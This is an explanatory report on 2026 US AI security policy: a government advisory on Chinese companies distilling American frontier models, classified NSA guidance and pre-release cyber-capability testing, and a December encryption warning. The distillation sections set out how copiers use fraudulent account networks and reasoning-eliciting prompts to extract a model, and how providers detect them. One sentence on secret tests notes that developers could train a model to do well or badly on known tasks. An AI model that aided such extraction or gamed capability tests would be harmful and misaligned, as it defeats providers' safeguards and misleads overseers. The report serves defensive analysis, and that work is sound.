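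To deal with the competitive pressure, the task force proposes that companies order the chips and construct the buildings now, but adopt the strictest rules only once their models are valuable enough. This would spare them years of inconvenience, but they would have to foresee that moment at least six months ahead. A foreign intelligence service that expects the change would have a strong incentive to steal the weights, or to get an informant hired, before it happens.

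## The 2026 US warning about Chinese companies copying AI models

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of copying American frontier models by asking them questions, a method that shielded rooms and slow connections do little to stop. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), is marked TLP:CLEAR, which lets anyone pass it on, so an engineer without a security clearance can read it and act on it.

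### How a distillation campaign works

Seven months earlier, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) had described such campaigns from the victim's side. Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China, so a company there that wants Claude's answers has to get them indirectly:

1. It buys access from a reseller that runs a large network of fraudulent accounts, both on Anthropic's own service and on cloud platforms that offer Claude. When Anthropic closes one account, the reseller opens another. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests.
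2. Its programs send huge numbers of prompts about a few valuable skills, such as coding. Some prompts ask Claude to write out its reasoning step by step, because worked reasoning teaches a method as well as an answer.
3. It trains its own model, the "student", to produce the same answers.

In the third step, the student reads a question and the beginning of Claude's answer, and gives a probability for each possible next word. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the words Claude actually used, training reduces

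loss = −log₂ *p*₁ − log₂ *p*₂ − …

If the student model gives Claude's next word a probability of 1/8, that word adds 3 bits to the loss, and if training raises the probability to 1/2, it adds 1 bit. Over millions of answers, the student learns patterns that also help it answer new questions. The company can also have Claude grade the student's answers and use the grades as rewards in training.

Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts, an average of roughly 700 per account. A busy programmer could send that many requests, so a single account may look ordinary. Anthropic recognised the campaigns by comparing accounts, which shared payment methods, sent nearly identical prompts and were active at coordinated times.

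### What the agencies allege

The six companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The NSA, CISA and the FBI say the companies have extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. (A token is a word or part of one.) The agencies list which American models each company copied and often which of its own models benefited. Moonshot, for example, allegedly used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

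Some of these details are hard to reconcile. The agencies write that DeepSeek copied twelve models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But the list includes two models released after that period, OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025). R1 had already come out in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later updates of R1 and V3 and got the end date wrong. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to download and adapt, so Moonshot did not need a false account to learn from it.

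The agencies also infer from the campaigns' scale and sophistication that distillation is "the core" of the companies' strategy. Scale is weak evidence in DeepSeek's case. Anthropic attributed just over 150,000 exchanges to it, under 1% of the total. Even at 10,000 tokens each, that would be 1.5 billion tokens, about a ten-thousandth of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek says it first trained V3. But a small amount of good data can matter a lot late in training, and DeepSeek used only about 800,000 examples to teach smaller models to reason. It may also have taken far more from other American companies than from Anthropic. The agencies could be right, but the published numbers don't establish it.

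### Warning signs and defences

The warning signs companies should look for are mostly patterns of behaviour, including accounts that use far more than their subscription would suggest, new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and traffic on the scale of a large business. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) also lists similar registration and payment details across accounts, frequent switching between models, and thousands to millions of queries on a single topic.

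The agencies match much of this behaviour to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. They also describe four techniques that the catalogue lacked:

- buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among staff
- sending all requests through one central system that chooses among models and providers
- automatically removing data that would identify the sender
- choosing routes to make the best use of quotas and keep costs down.

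The most unusual defence is to give suspected copiers worse answers without telling them. The provider might shorten the model's reasoning, have it reach the answer by a different but correct route, or vary its style. The agencies want providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, but to hide them from suspected copiers, who might otherwise switch accounts.

Providers will also mistake some honest customers for copiers. Suppose a provider has ten million accounts, and 24,000 of them belong to copiers. If its detector catches 90% of the copiers and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other accounts, it will flag 21,600 copiers and nearly 50,000 honest customers. About seven in ten of the people who get worse answers will have done nothing wrong, and nobody will tell them that their answers are worse. The provider could reduce the harm by requiring several signs of copying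 before it acts, but it would then miss more copiers.

### How a secret report becomes a public one

American intelligence reports often contain a "tear line", which separates the classified account from a sanitised version for readers who aren't allowed to see the rest. Under a 2012 directive, agencies are to write the sanitised version so that it gives the substance without identifying sources, methods or operational details.

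Suppose the NSA is reading messages inside a Chinese AI company. An engineer writes that account group 7 is getting worse answers than group 3 to the same forty test questions, and moves the traffic to group 3. An analyst might turn this into a public warning as follows:

1. The analyst separates the fact, that the company tests for degraded answers, from the means of learning it, which was an intercepted message.
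2. The analyst removes the group numbers, the forty questions and the date. Only a few engineers knew them, so publishing them would show the company which conversation the NSA had read.
3. The analyst looks for another possible source. If an American provider's logs also show the same questions arriving from several accounts, the NSA can be more specific, because the company may assume that the provider noticed.
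4. The unit that intercepted the message checks the draft and can ask for vaguer wording.

The published result might be a reference to "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks to detect defensive countermeasures", a phrase from the real advisory. Nobody outside the agencies knows how they learned of these tests. A provider can still use the warning, for example by making its degraded answers harder to distinguish from normal ones. But if it had the forty questions, it could have recognised the test and answered it perfectly while degrading its other answers.

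A sanitised version can also keep the analysts' degree of certainty. NSA, CISA and FBI state the companies' conduct as fact but write only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it. *Words of Estimative Probability, Analytic Confidences, and Structured Analytic Techniques*, a guide from the non-profit Center for Internet Security, defines "likely" as a probability of 55% to 80%. It treats confidence separately, as a judgement about the quality and quantity of the sources. An analyst could think something 70% likely based on one doubtful informant or ten good ones, so "likely" alone doesn't show how strong the sources are. The agencies also apply the word only to the government's awareness, and SecureWorld points out that they present no direct evidence that the Chinese state directed the campaigns.

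Without the sources, readers can't tell whether the agencies confirmed Anthropic's findings or repeated them. Anthropic said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with "relevant authorities". If the agencies relied on those, the NSA's warning doesn't independently confirm Anthropic's claims. Anthropic had explained its attribution in more detail. It had matched internet addresses and other data attached to the requests, and in DeepSeek's case had traced accounts to specific researchers. Industry partners had sometimes seen the same actors on their own platforms.

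### What was already public

OpenAI and Google had also reported distillation attacks in February, and Lawfare cites one that used 100,000 queries to Google's Gemini. On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, blamed actors based mostly in China for "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" in a memorandum to federal agencies, as reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The next day the State Department sent its diplomats a cable telling them to raise the matter abroad. Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026) carries Reuters' account of the cable, and TechRadar's *US State Department upgrades AI theft accusations* notes that the cable also mentioned Moonshot and MiniMax.

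| Item in the advisory | Already public | What the agencies added |
|---|---|---|
| False accounts and resold access | Anthropic in February, the White House in April | The Chinese market's name for the resellers, "transfer stations", and more on how companies route requests |
| DeepSeek's prompts for step-by-step reasoning | Anthropic | Little |
| MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours | Anthropic | An interpretation, that MiniMax was watching for releases and had prepared its systems |
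| Companies named | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in Anthropic's post | Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI |
| Moonshot's use of Claude Fable 5 | Kratsios, earlier in the summer | Three agencies' endorsement |
| Size of the campaigns | Exact counts for Claude from Anthropic | Vaguer totals that cover several American developers |
| Silently degraded answers | Anthropic was developing ways to make answers less useful for copying | Specific methods, and advice on whom to tell |

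CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports Kratsios's earlier accusation about Fable 5.

The warning's most useful addition is its view across providers. Anthropic can see what MiniMax sends to Claude but not what it sends to Gemini. The agencies could have assembled this picture from the American companies' reports, without spying. The details most likely to have come from spying are the central routing system, the cost calculations and the tests for degraded answers, because these run on the copier's side and a provider sees only their effects. But a reseller's former customer could also have described them, or an analyst could have inferred them from traffic.

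### Theft, or common practice

The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* reports that China's foreign ministry called on Washington to stop making such claims, and that its spokesperson, Mao Ning, credited China's progress in AI to self-reliance. The commerce ministry had already answered the accusations about Kimi K3 that summer. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, the ministry denies that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argues that distillation is widespread in both countries. Distillation is widespread in both countries, but that doesn't support the ministry's denial.

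Distillation is common. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher who testified to the US Senate in April, noted that Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling larger ones, and that academics routinely distil companies' models for research. But she saw strong evidence that Chinese firms were distilling American models. The agencies object specifically to the false accounts, the evasion of regional limits and the breach of the providers' terms of use.

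Some see the copying as a commercial dispute because terms of use are a contract. The Chinese companies paid for at least some of the answers, and the developers who complain face lawsuits from writers and artists over their own training data. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai say the US government turned a technical dispute into a pretext for technology controls. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the outcome and has long supported restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

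Just Security bases its case for government action on the risk that copied abilities will reach China's military and intelligence services, rather than on the developers' losses. Anthropic adds that a copied model probably won't keep the original's safeguards against, for example, helping to make biological weapons. These are reasonable grounds for an intelligence agency to get involved, but they depend on how much ability a copying campaign transfers, which the list of copied models doesn't measure.

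### From an advisory to a standard

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Less than eight weeks later, the agencies accused it of copying Fable 5 to build the model. By comparison, the standard EN 304 223 took two years to develop. Even if it had worked faster, a committee open to Chinese companies could hardly have named Moonshot.

But such specific advice goes out of date quickly. Anthropic has since restricted how its interface handles records of Claude's reasoning, because editing the conversation around them was a common way to distil a model. The restriction applies only to new accounts for Fable 5.1, but to all accounts for Fable 5.2. Copiers will look for another method, so a list of warning signs from September may soon be incomplete.

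The advisory isn't binding, and no auditor can certify that a company has followed it. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes a House bill that would have the government list companies responsible for such copying and would authorise sanctions against them. The bill would put pressure on those companies but would not make American providers monitor their customers' accounts. Most of the advisory's other readers can do even less about the copying. WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) passed the warning to water utilities and suggested asking their AI suppliers how they detect account abuse.

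One of the three main recommendations contains a sentence that could go into a standard almost unchanged. It calls for companies to monitor the ratio of usage to subscription, new accounts that start at maximum usage, and traffic on the scale of a large business. An auditor could check that a provider records all three and investigates unusual cases without knowing anything about China. The standard should have each provider set the exact thresholds and show them only to the auditor, because copiers would stay just below a published limit. This would add some detail to EN 304 223's general duty to limit attacks through the query interface.

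Secretly degrading answers to suspected customers would be a poor requirement for a standard. An auditor checking compliance would have to see which customers the provider suspects and judge whether the suspicion was fair, and the customers couldn't contest a decision they didn't know about. A standard could more sensibly require providers to measure how often they flag honest accounts.

A standard cannot require companies to share intelligence until someone organises the sharing. Fudan University's account mentions work against unauthorised distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of large AI developers, but the agencies also want cloud platforms and resellers to take part. SecureWorld notes that the agencies did not propose who should convene this or how to protect participants legally. Descriptions of attacks are easier to share. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration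 with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes how companies help to expand the ATLAS catalogue. If its editors add the four missing techniques, a standard could require providers to test against the latest version, without the committee having to vote again each time the copiers changed their methods.

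## Classified guidance and classified tests for US AI developers

The distillation advisory gave everyone a sanitised version of what the agencies knew. The US government can also share classified information with chosen AI companies, and three measures adopted between December 2025 and June 2026 provide for this. Congress told the NSA in the annual defence act to write guidance on protecting AI from hostile states. President Trump told officials in a memorandum, NSPM-11, to help willing companies with their security. In Executive Order 14409, he ordered a classified test to decide which new models the government would like to examine before release.

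| Measure | Secret part | Who receives it | Who has to obey | Due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 6601 of the defence act, 18 December 2025 | Any guidance that the NSA's director chooses to classify | Agencies, researchers and companies that the director selects | The director, who must write and share the guidance; its readers may ignore it | No date |
| NSPM-11, 5 June 2026 | An annex, and any intelligence shared with companies | For the annex, not stated; for the intelligence, willing companies | Government agencies, and companies through their contracts | Annex by 3 September 2026, partnerships by 3 October |
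| Executive Order 14409, 2 June 2026 | The test and its pass mark | The agencies that run it, and developers "as appropriate" | Government agencies; developers take part voluntarily | 1 August 2026 |

### Guidance that the NSA may classify

The defence act's provision, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025), gives the NSA's director three subjects to cover:

- weaknesses in advanced AI, especially those that matter for protecting it from theft or sabotage by hostile states
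- points in the supply chain or in development where access would help such a state improve its own AI or tamper with American systems
- ways to prevent, detect and recover from these states' cyberattacks.

Although the director "shall publish" the guidance, the same sentence of the law lets him decide which agencies, researchers and companies should have it, and whether to share it "at unclassified or classified levels". A classified document sent to three companies would probably satisfy the requirement.

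Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the NSA has done the work described in Section 6601, because Congress set no deadline there and asked for no report. Some of the NSA's public guidance from 2026, including its guidance on supply chains and distillation, covers the same subjects. A company might also have classified guidance under the section that it can't mention, so the lack of a public document wouldn't prove that the NSA had written nothing.

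### What the Playbook bill would have required

Section 6601 grew from U.S. Congress' *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), or H.R. 3919, which two Republicans and two Democrats introduced in the House in June 2025. The bill would have directed the NSA to write an "AI Security Playbook".

| Subject | Playbook bill | Section 6601 |
|---|---|---|
| Public text | An unclassified part for industry, and a public version of the final report | The director decides |
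| Reports to Congress | After 90 and 270 days | None |
| Attackers | States and "other highly resourced actors" | States |
| Harm | Theft, including by insiders, through side channels and through public interfaces | Theft and sabotage, with no list of methods |
| Government's role | Identify any levels of security that need substantial government involvement, and analyse how to provide it | Not mentioned |
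| Work with outsiders | The NSA must interview experts, meet developers and visit their facilities | The NSA may collaborate |

The public lost most from the first two changes. If Congress had kept the bill's timetable, the NSA would have had to give Congress a progress report by 18 March 2026 and a final report, with a public version, by 14 September. The bill also allowed the NSA to put intelligence assessments and detailed methods in a classified annex, but required general guidelines to appear in a part that companies could read without clearances. Section 6601 doesn't require the director to write an unclassified part.

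The bill would have required the NSA to study which protections AI companies can't provide without the government, a question that the draft Security Level 5 standard leaves open. The study would have included a hypothetical project to build advanced AI in a highly secure government environment, with staff vetting, security clearances and counterintelligence. Some members of Congress may have feared that such a study would lead to government control of the industry, although the bill stated that this part authorised no regulation.

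The bill's definition of theft also included bribing insiders and capturing signals that leak from hardware, the two methods that the NSA's 2024 guidance covered least well. Section 6601 allows the NSA to cover them, but guidance about network intrusions alone could meet its terms. The bill would also have required the NSA to work with a federally funded research centre that had already studied how to protect AI models from nation-states. RAND, which runs several such centres, had published its report on model weights a year earlier.

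The bill covered only theft. Congress improved on it in one respect by adding sabotage, since a foreign service that can't copy a model might still corrupt it. The bill would not have made the drafting open either, because it exempted the NSA's meetings with industry from the advisory committee law, which normally requires public access.

### Help for willing companies

In NSPM-11, published as the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), President Trump gave the NSA's AI security center and several departments 120 days to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the most advanced American AI. The partnerships may include:

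- sharing intelligence about threats
- testing AI systems together by attacking them
- helping companies vet their staff
- researching defences that companies can't develop alone
- improving the physical security and cybersecurity of data centres
- giving technical support like that which defence contractors receive.

This is close to what the SL5 draft and other security experts had called for. Vetting may be the most valuable item, since companies can't search intelligence files. It also shows the problem with acting on secret advice. If an official warns a company against an applicant, the company may be unable to tell her why it rejected her, and neither can find out whether the official confused her with somebody else.

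The president did not promise any particular item on the list, set aside money or explain how a company qualifies. By December 2026 the NSA and AI laboratories were cooperating in some form. *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026) quotes an NSA statement that they were defending together against foreign intelligence services. The statement does not mention the memorandum, name the companies or describe the terms.

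The memorandum devotes one sentence to its classified annex and gives the annex's purpose only as addressing "sensitive national security issues". That sentence appears in a section on autonomous weapons, government contracts and the agencies' own use of AI, so the annex may have little to do with protecting AI companies. The memorandum also gave officials 120 days to draft basic AI security practices for national security agencies and submit them for review "prior to publication". These practices could help AI companies more than the annex, since companies could copy them, as the SL5 draft copied the rules for secure rooms.

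Companies choose whether to join a partnership, but those that sell to national security agencies have obligations under the same memorandum. Unless agencies grant a waiver, they must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. One policy is that no company may be able to disable or materially change an AI system that the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval.

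Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, trace this policy to a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop contract terms barring its model's use in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. A company in such a dispute has reason to hesitate before letting the same government inspect its data centres and advise on its hiring. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, considers trust the memorandum's central problem.

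### A secret test and a voluntary review

Executive Order 14409 concerns what a model can do more than how well its developer protects it. The order's text sets out a process with these steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model".
2. Officials measure the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks with a classified set of tests. The NSA's director decides whether it is covered, after consulting the White House's cyber and science advisers and CISA.
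3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to anyone else.
4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who use the model early to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.
5. The developer releases the model to the public.

The 30 days cover only the time before the trusted partners get the model. The order doesn't limit how long the partners may have it before the public does, so the whole process could take months.

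There are good reasons to keep parts of such a test secret. If developers knew the exact tasks, they could train a model to do well or badly on them. Some tasks may also use unpatched software flaws or the NSA's own methods. But the NSA could keep its test networks secret and still publish its criterion, for example that a model is covered if it can break into a well-defended company network without human help. A developer could then build its own test and make a reasonable guess at the result of the NSA's.

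Nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but that wording doesn't stop officials from using other powers, such as those over contracts or exports. The order also lets developers choose whether to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the government could miss dangerous models if major developers declined, if the criteria were too narrow or if 30 days were too short. It added that federal systems holding details of so many models could become a target.

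### What is known about the framework

The government finished the framework for this process on time, a White House official confirmed to Axios. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that officials went through the framework with a larger group of companies on 4 August, and that those companies agreed to it. The White House did not publish the framework.

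Some of the contents leaked on the day of the meeting. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people who were briefed, reports that a covered model is one with closed source code, state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and that the framework does not clearly define the last two criteria. During the 30 days, the rules would limit employees' access to the model and require high-security storage and detailed logs of who used it. Officials encouraged companies to hand over models that were nearly ready for release.

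The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download. Restricting an open model after release would be pointless because the developer can't take back the copies. A review before release would therefore matter more for a dangerous open model than for a closed one, which its developer can withdraw or repair.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. The first release contained 132 pages, almost all blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). On 30 October, the White House's cyber office refused to release any part of another 30 records, although the government had reached an agreement with the group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

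Because the group had sued, the government also gave it an index describing each record it was withholding, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises:

- The framework is seven pages long and dates from 31 July.
- A draft of the executive order, dated 24 May and also seven pages long, is the only record the government offers on its legal authority.
- The other 28 records, 46 pages in all, are almost all emails telling AI laboratories which trusted partners officials had cleared for early access to a covered model.

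The emails are dated from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were clearing partners for at least one covered model five weeks before they finished the framework. The government also said that it had drawn the partners from confidential customer lists. A hospital or bank seems to have been most likely to get early access if it was already a customer of a leading laboratory.

The government withheld the framework partly under the exemption for classified information, but Constantin (2026) had reported in August, in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, that only the tests and thresholds were classified. Either that report was wrong, or part of the framework was classified from the start, or officials classified it later, which US rules allow under certain conditions even after someone has requested a document. A judge could settle whether the exemption applies.

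### A secret requirement and uncleared staff

Suppose an AI laboratory has 3,000 employees. About 900 are foreign citizens, who can't normally hold an American security clearance, and only twelve of the Americans have one. The NSA shows five of the twelve a classified requirement that gives the laboratory 30 days to disconnect the maintenance chip described in the earlier examples. The laboratory has 20,000 servers, and the 2,000 with the chip are all the same model.

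1. **Reading the requirement.** The five engineers can't put it into the laboratory's email or task system. If the laboratory has no approved room for classified papers, they have to read it in a government office and leave it there. The head of hardware, who knows the servers best, is Dutch and can't see it.
2. **Writing an unclassified order.** The engineers agree with the NSA on wording that leaves out the foreign service and the chip: "Disconnect remote maintenance on the servers listed below." They give the reason as a security review, which is true but doesn't explain much.
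3. **Hiding the target.** A list of exactly 2,000 servers would show any technician which model was the problem. Each server takes 15 minutes, and twenty technicians can work 160 hours a day between them. They could finish the 2,000 in just over three days, but all 20,000 would take 31 working days and miss the deadline. The engineers therefore add two other server models, with 4,000 servers between them, and the job takes between nine and ten days. They have to include every server of those two models. If they picked 4,000 at random from the rest, anyone who compared the list with the inventory would see that only one model was on it in full.
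4. **Answering questions.** A technician reports that 300 of the servers could overheat unnoticed without remote maintenance, and asks to leave them connected. Only the five engineers can judge whether that is safe. If they refuse, they can't explain why, and a helpful colleague who thinks the rule is pointless may reconnect the servers a month later.
5. **Checking the work.** An auditor without a clearance can confirm that nobody has missed a server. Whether the chip has another way to send data out is a question for the five engineers or the NSA.

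The laboratory is protected in this case, but at about three times the cost of an open instruction. It also depends on five people who know the NSA's classified information and whom a foreign intelligence service would want to recruit. Clearing more staff would spread the work and the knowledge, but it wouldn't help the head of hardware.

The method fails if the requirement concerns the research itself. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, describes possible rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. The laboratory couldn't reword such a rule for its uncleared staff, because the rule would forbid them to do the work. It would have to take all 900 foreign employees off these projects, along with nearly all the Americans.

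### The case for government protection

In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) want the US government to treat the security of leading AI laboratories "as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision". The scale of the threat supports them. Attackers in RAND's strongest category can spend up to $1 billion on a single operation, and no company can read a foreign intelligence service's messages to find out whether it is the target. The NSA said in its December statement that foreign services "are actively targeting" the laboratories' "models, research, and people". We can't check that claim, but we would be surprised if it were false.

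Supporters also say that the NSA is the right agency for the job. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) argues that no other federal agency has the skills and staff to test the best models by carrying out attacks with them. CAISI, with its small budget, would struggle to match the NSA, and a test of hacking ability is more useful if its designers know how real operations work.

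These are strong arguments for sharing intelligence, helping with vetting and letting the NSA design difficult tests, but not for keeping the rules for taking part secret from companies. The order calls for provisions on confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property, and a foreign spy would gain little from knowing, for example, who owns the notes officials take during a review.

### The case against secret rules

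Developers can't easily contest secret criteria. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that they may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold, and that nobody outside the government can comment on the criteria, as they could on a NIST draft. Even a test run in good faith can give the wrong result. Suppose the NSA gives a model 40 tasks, with one attempt at each, and counts it as covered if it completes at least 24. A model that would complete half of such tasks in the long run has about a 13% chance of reaching 24 by luck, and a more dangerous model that would complete 65% has about a 20% chance of falling short. A developer told only the verdict can't tell whether the result was close enough to justify asking for more attempts.

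The NSA's director also helps set the threshold and then decides who has crossed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes adding outside assessors from federally funded research centres, which have cleared staff and secure buildings and don't depend on money from AI developers. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners. The assessors would catch some technical mistakes without the test being released. But the proposed centres work under contracts with the Department of Defense, to which the NSA belongs, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the NSA.

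Critics also say that the secrecy favours large companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only selected companies would know the details. The three laboratories that commented on the draft could influence rules that their competitors had never seen.

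The same three companies are also the most likely to have a release delayed, which partly offsets their advantage, and companies with less advanced models will probably fall outside the framework. Smaller developers suffer more from not being able to plan. One that expects to reach the frontier in a year doesn't know what secure storage and logs to prepare, or how long to tell its investors a review will take. A company with few staff who hold security clearances would also find it harder to discuss a classified result.

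Testing has also moved away from CAISI, a more open body, though it was never very open. In May 2026 CAISI was expanding its role with new agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service, but CAISI published some findings. Officials then told it to pause its public reports while they put the new order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The U.S. Senate's *CAISI Letter* (2026) raised the matter as early as June. The order assigns development of the classified tests to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, and requires only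 that the Commerce Department be consulted through NIST.

More than two dozen groups from the left and right called for the public release of the White House AI framework in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which Semafor reported. The groups support the government's aim of staying ahead of China and argue that more public discussion would help. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), U.S. senators called for a public framework set in law. They also asked the administration to explain its current policy in an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary. The Playbook bill would have required the same arrangement of the NSA.

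In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments. Developers who have read the framework presumably know the answer, but Britain's AI testers may not, even though they might lose access to a model because of such a restriction.

### Reports of rejected models

A voluntary review matters less if developers can ignore the result. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the current review is voluntary "in name only". Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) goes further, describing the executive branch as choosing which companies can release their products. When Protect Democracy sued in September, it had little public evidence that any release had been refused.

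On 6 December 2026, VandeHei reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", and that the NSA examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slowed them. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime", although he approved of the government's efforts overall. He did not name the models, give dates or explain what happened to them. "Rejected" could mean that officials forbade a release, that they asked for a delay and the company agreed, or that they refused to clear its trusted partners. In the same article, VandeHei reported a request that laboratories pause some research on encryption, but he could not establish whether all of them had complied.

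The NSA responded two days later, telling Lotz that it "is not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" and that its work with the laboratories allows them to develop their technology "at full speed with confidence". This contradicts the claim that the NSA slows models down, at least if delaying a release counts as slowing an advance. The statement doesn't address whether the administration has rejected any models. VandeHei attributed the rejections to the administration, and the White House or another department could have rejected the models on the NSA's advice.

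Part of his account has some independent support. In July, before the voluntary framework was finished, the Congressional Research Service mentioned that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber abilities. The government must therefore have used some other means. This makes further cases more believable, but it doesn't show that there were several or that the classified test led to them.

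The government could clear up much of this without revealing any test questions. It already reports how many software flaws it discloses to manufacturers each year. It could also report how many models it has reviewed, how many it found to be covered, how long the reviews took, and how often a developer changed or delayed a release afterwards. Developers could publish some of the same facts about their own models unless the framework forbids it, but only people who have read the seven-page document know whether it does.

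## The December 2026 warning to replace current encryption

In the first week of December 2026, American officials urged organisations to replace much of the encryption they use, partly because of weaknesses they would not describe. AI companies had found these weaknesses and told the government privately. Two days before the warning, Anthropic had published results about a different kind of encryption. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complained that people were confusing the two.

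### The old encryption and its replacement

Before two computers can exchange encrypted messages, they have to agree on a key, and most do this with an elliptic curve. Both start from the same public point, *G*. One computer picks a secret number *a* and sends *aG*, and the other picks *b* and sends *bG*. Each multiplies what it receives by its own secret number, so both end up with *abG*. An eavesdropper sees *aG* and *bG* but needs *a* or *b*, and nobody has published a practical way to find them with an ordinary computer. The most common curves, P-256 and Curve25519, use numbers of about 256 bits, and the best public attack on them takes roughly 2^128 steps. An older system, RSA, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a very large number.

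A large quantum computer could solve both problems. Nobody has built one large enough, but a spy can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. In 2016, NIST therefore began an open competition for replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography. In August 2024 it standardised ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. Both rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. An ML-KEM public key is in effect a set of equations about secret numbers, with a small random error added to each. Nobody knows a practical way to solve these equations, though they would be easy to solve without the errors.

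### Anthropic's lattice results

On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers of results about lattices found by an internal Claude model. Three support the security of some kinds of lattice encryption. The fourth describes a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in "quasi-polynomial" time, which grows much more slowly than exponential time. For a problem of size 1,024, an exponential method might take 2^1,024 steps and a quasi-polynomial one 2^100, which is still far too many to run.

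Anyone can examine these papers, and a computer has checked the proofs. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, although it expects the attack to improve. NIST (2026) also assessed the results and said it "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards.

### The warning and the statements that followed

On 2 December, NSA (2026) advised the owners, operators and vendors of National Security Systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It mentioned the familiar concern about quantum computers and added that AI companies had told the government of new findings that weaken some of today's encryption. The agency did not specify which kinds of encryption. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare" in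 an interview for *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026).

The same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office told a wider audience in a joint statement that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the government's advice in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

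The two government texts can both be right, although they sound contradictory. An organisation that needs five years to replace its encryption may have to start at once to avoid an attack that is still years away. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, described the warning as a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency, according to Soghoian.

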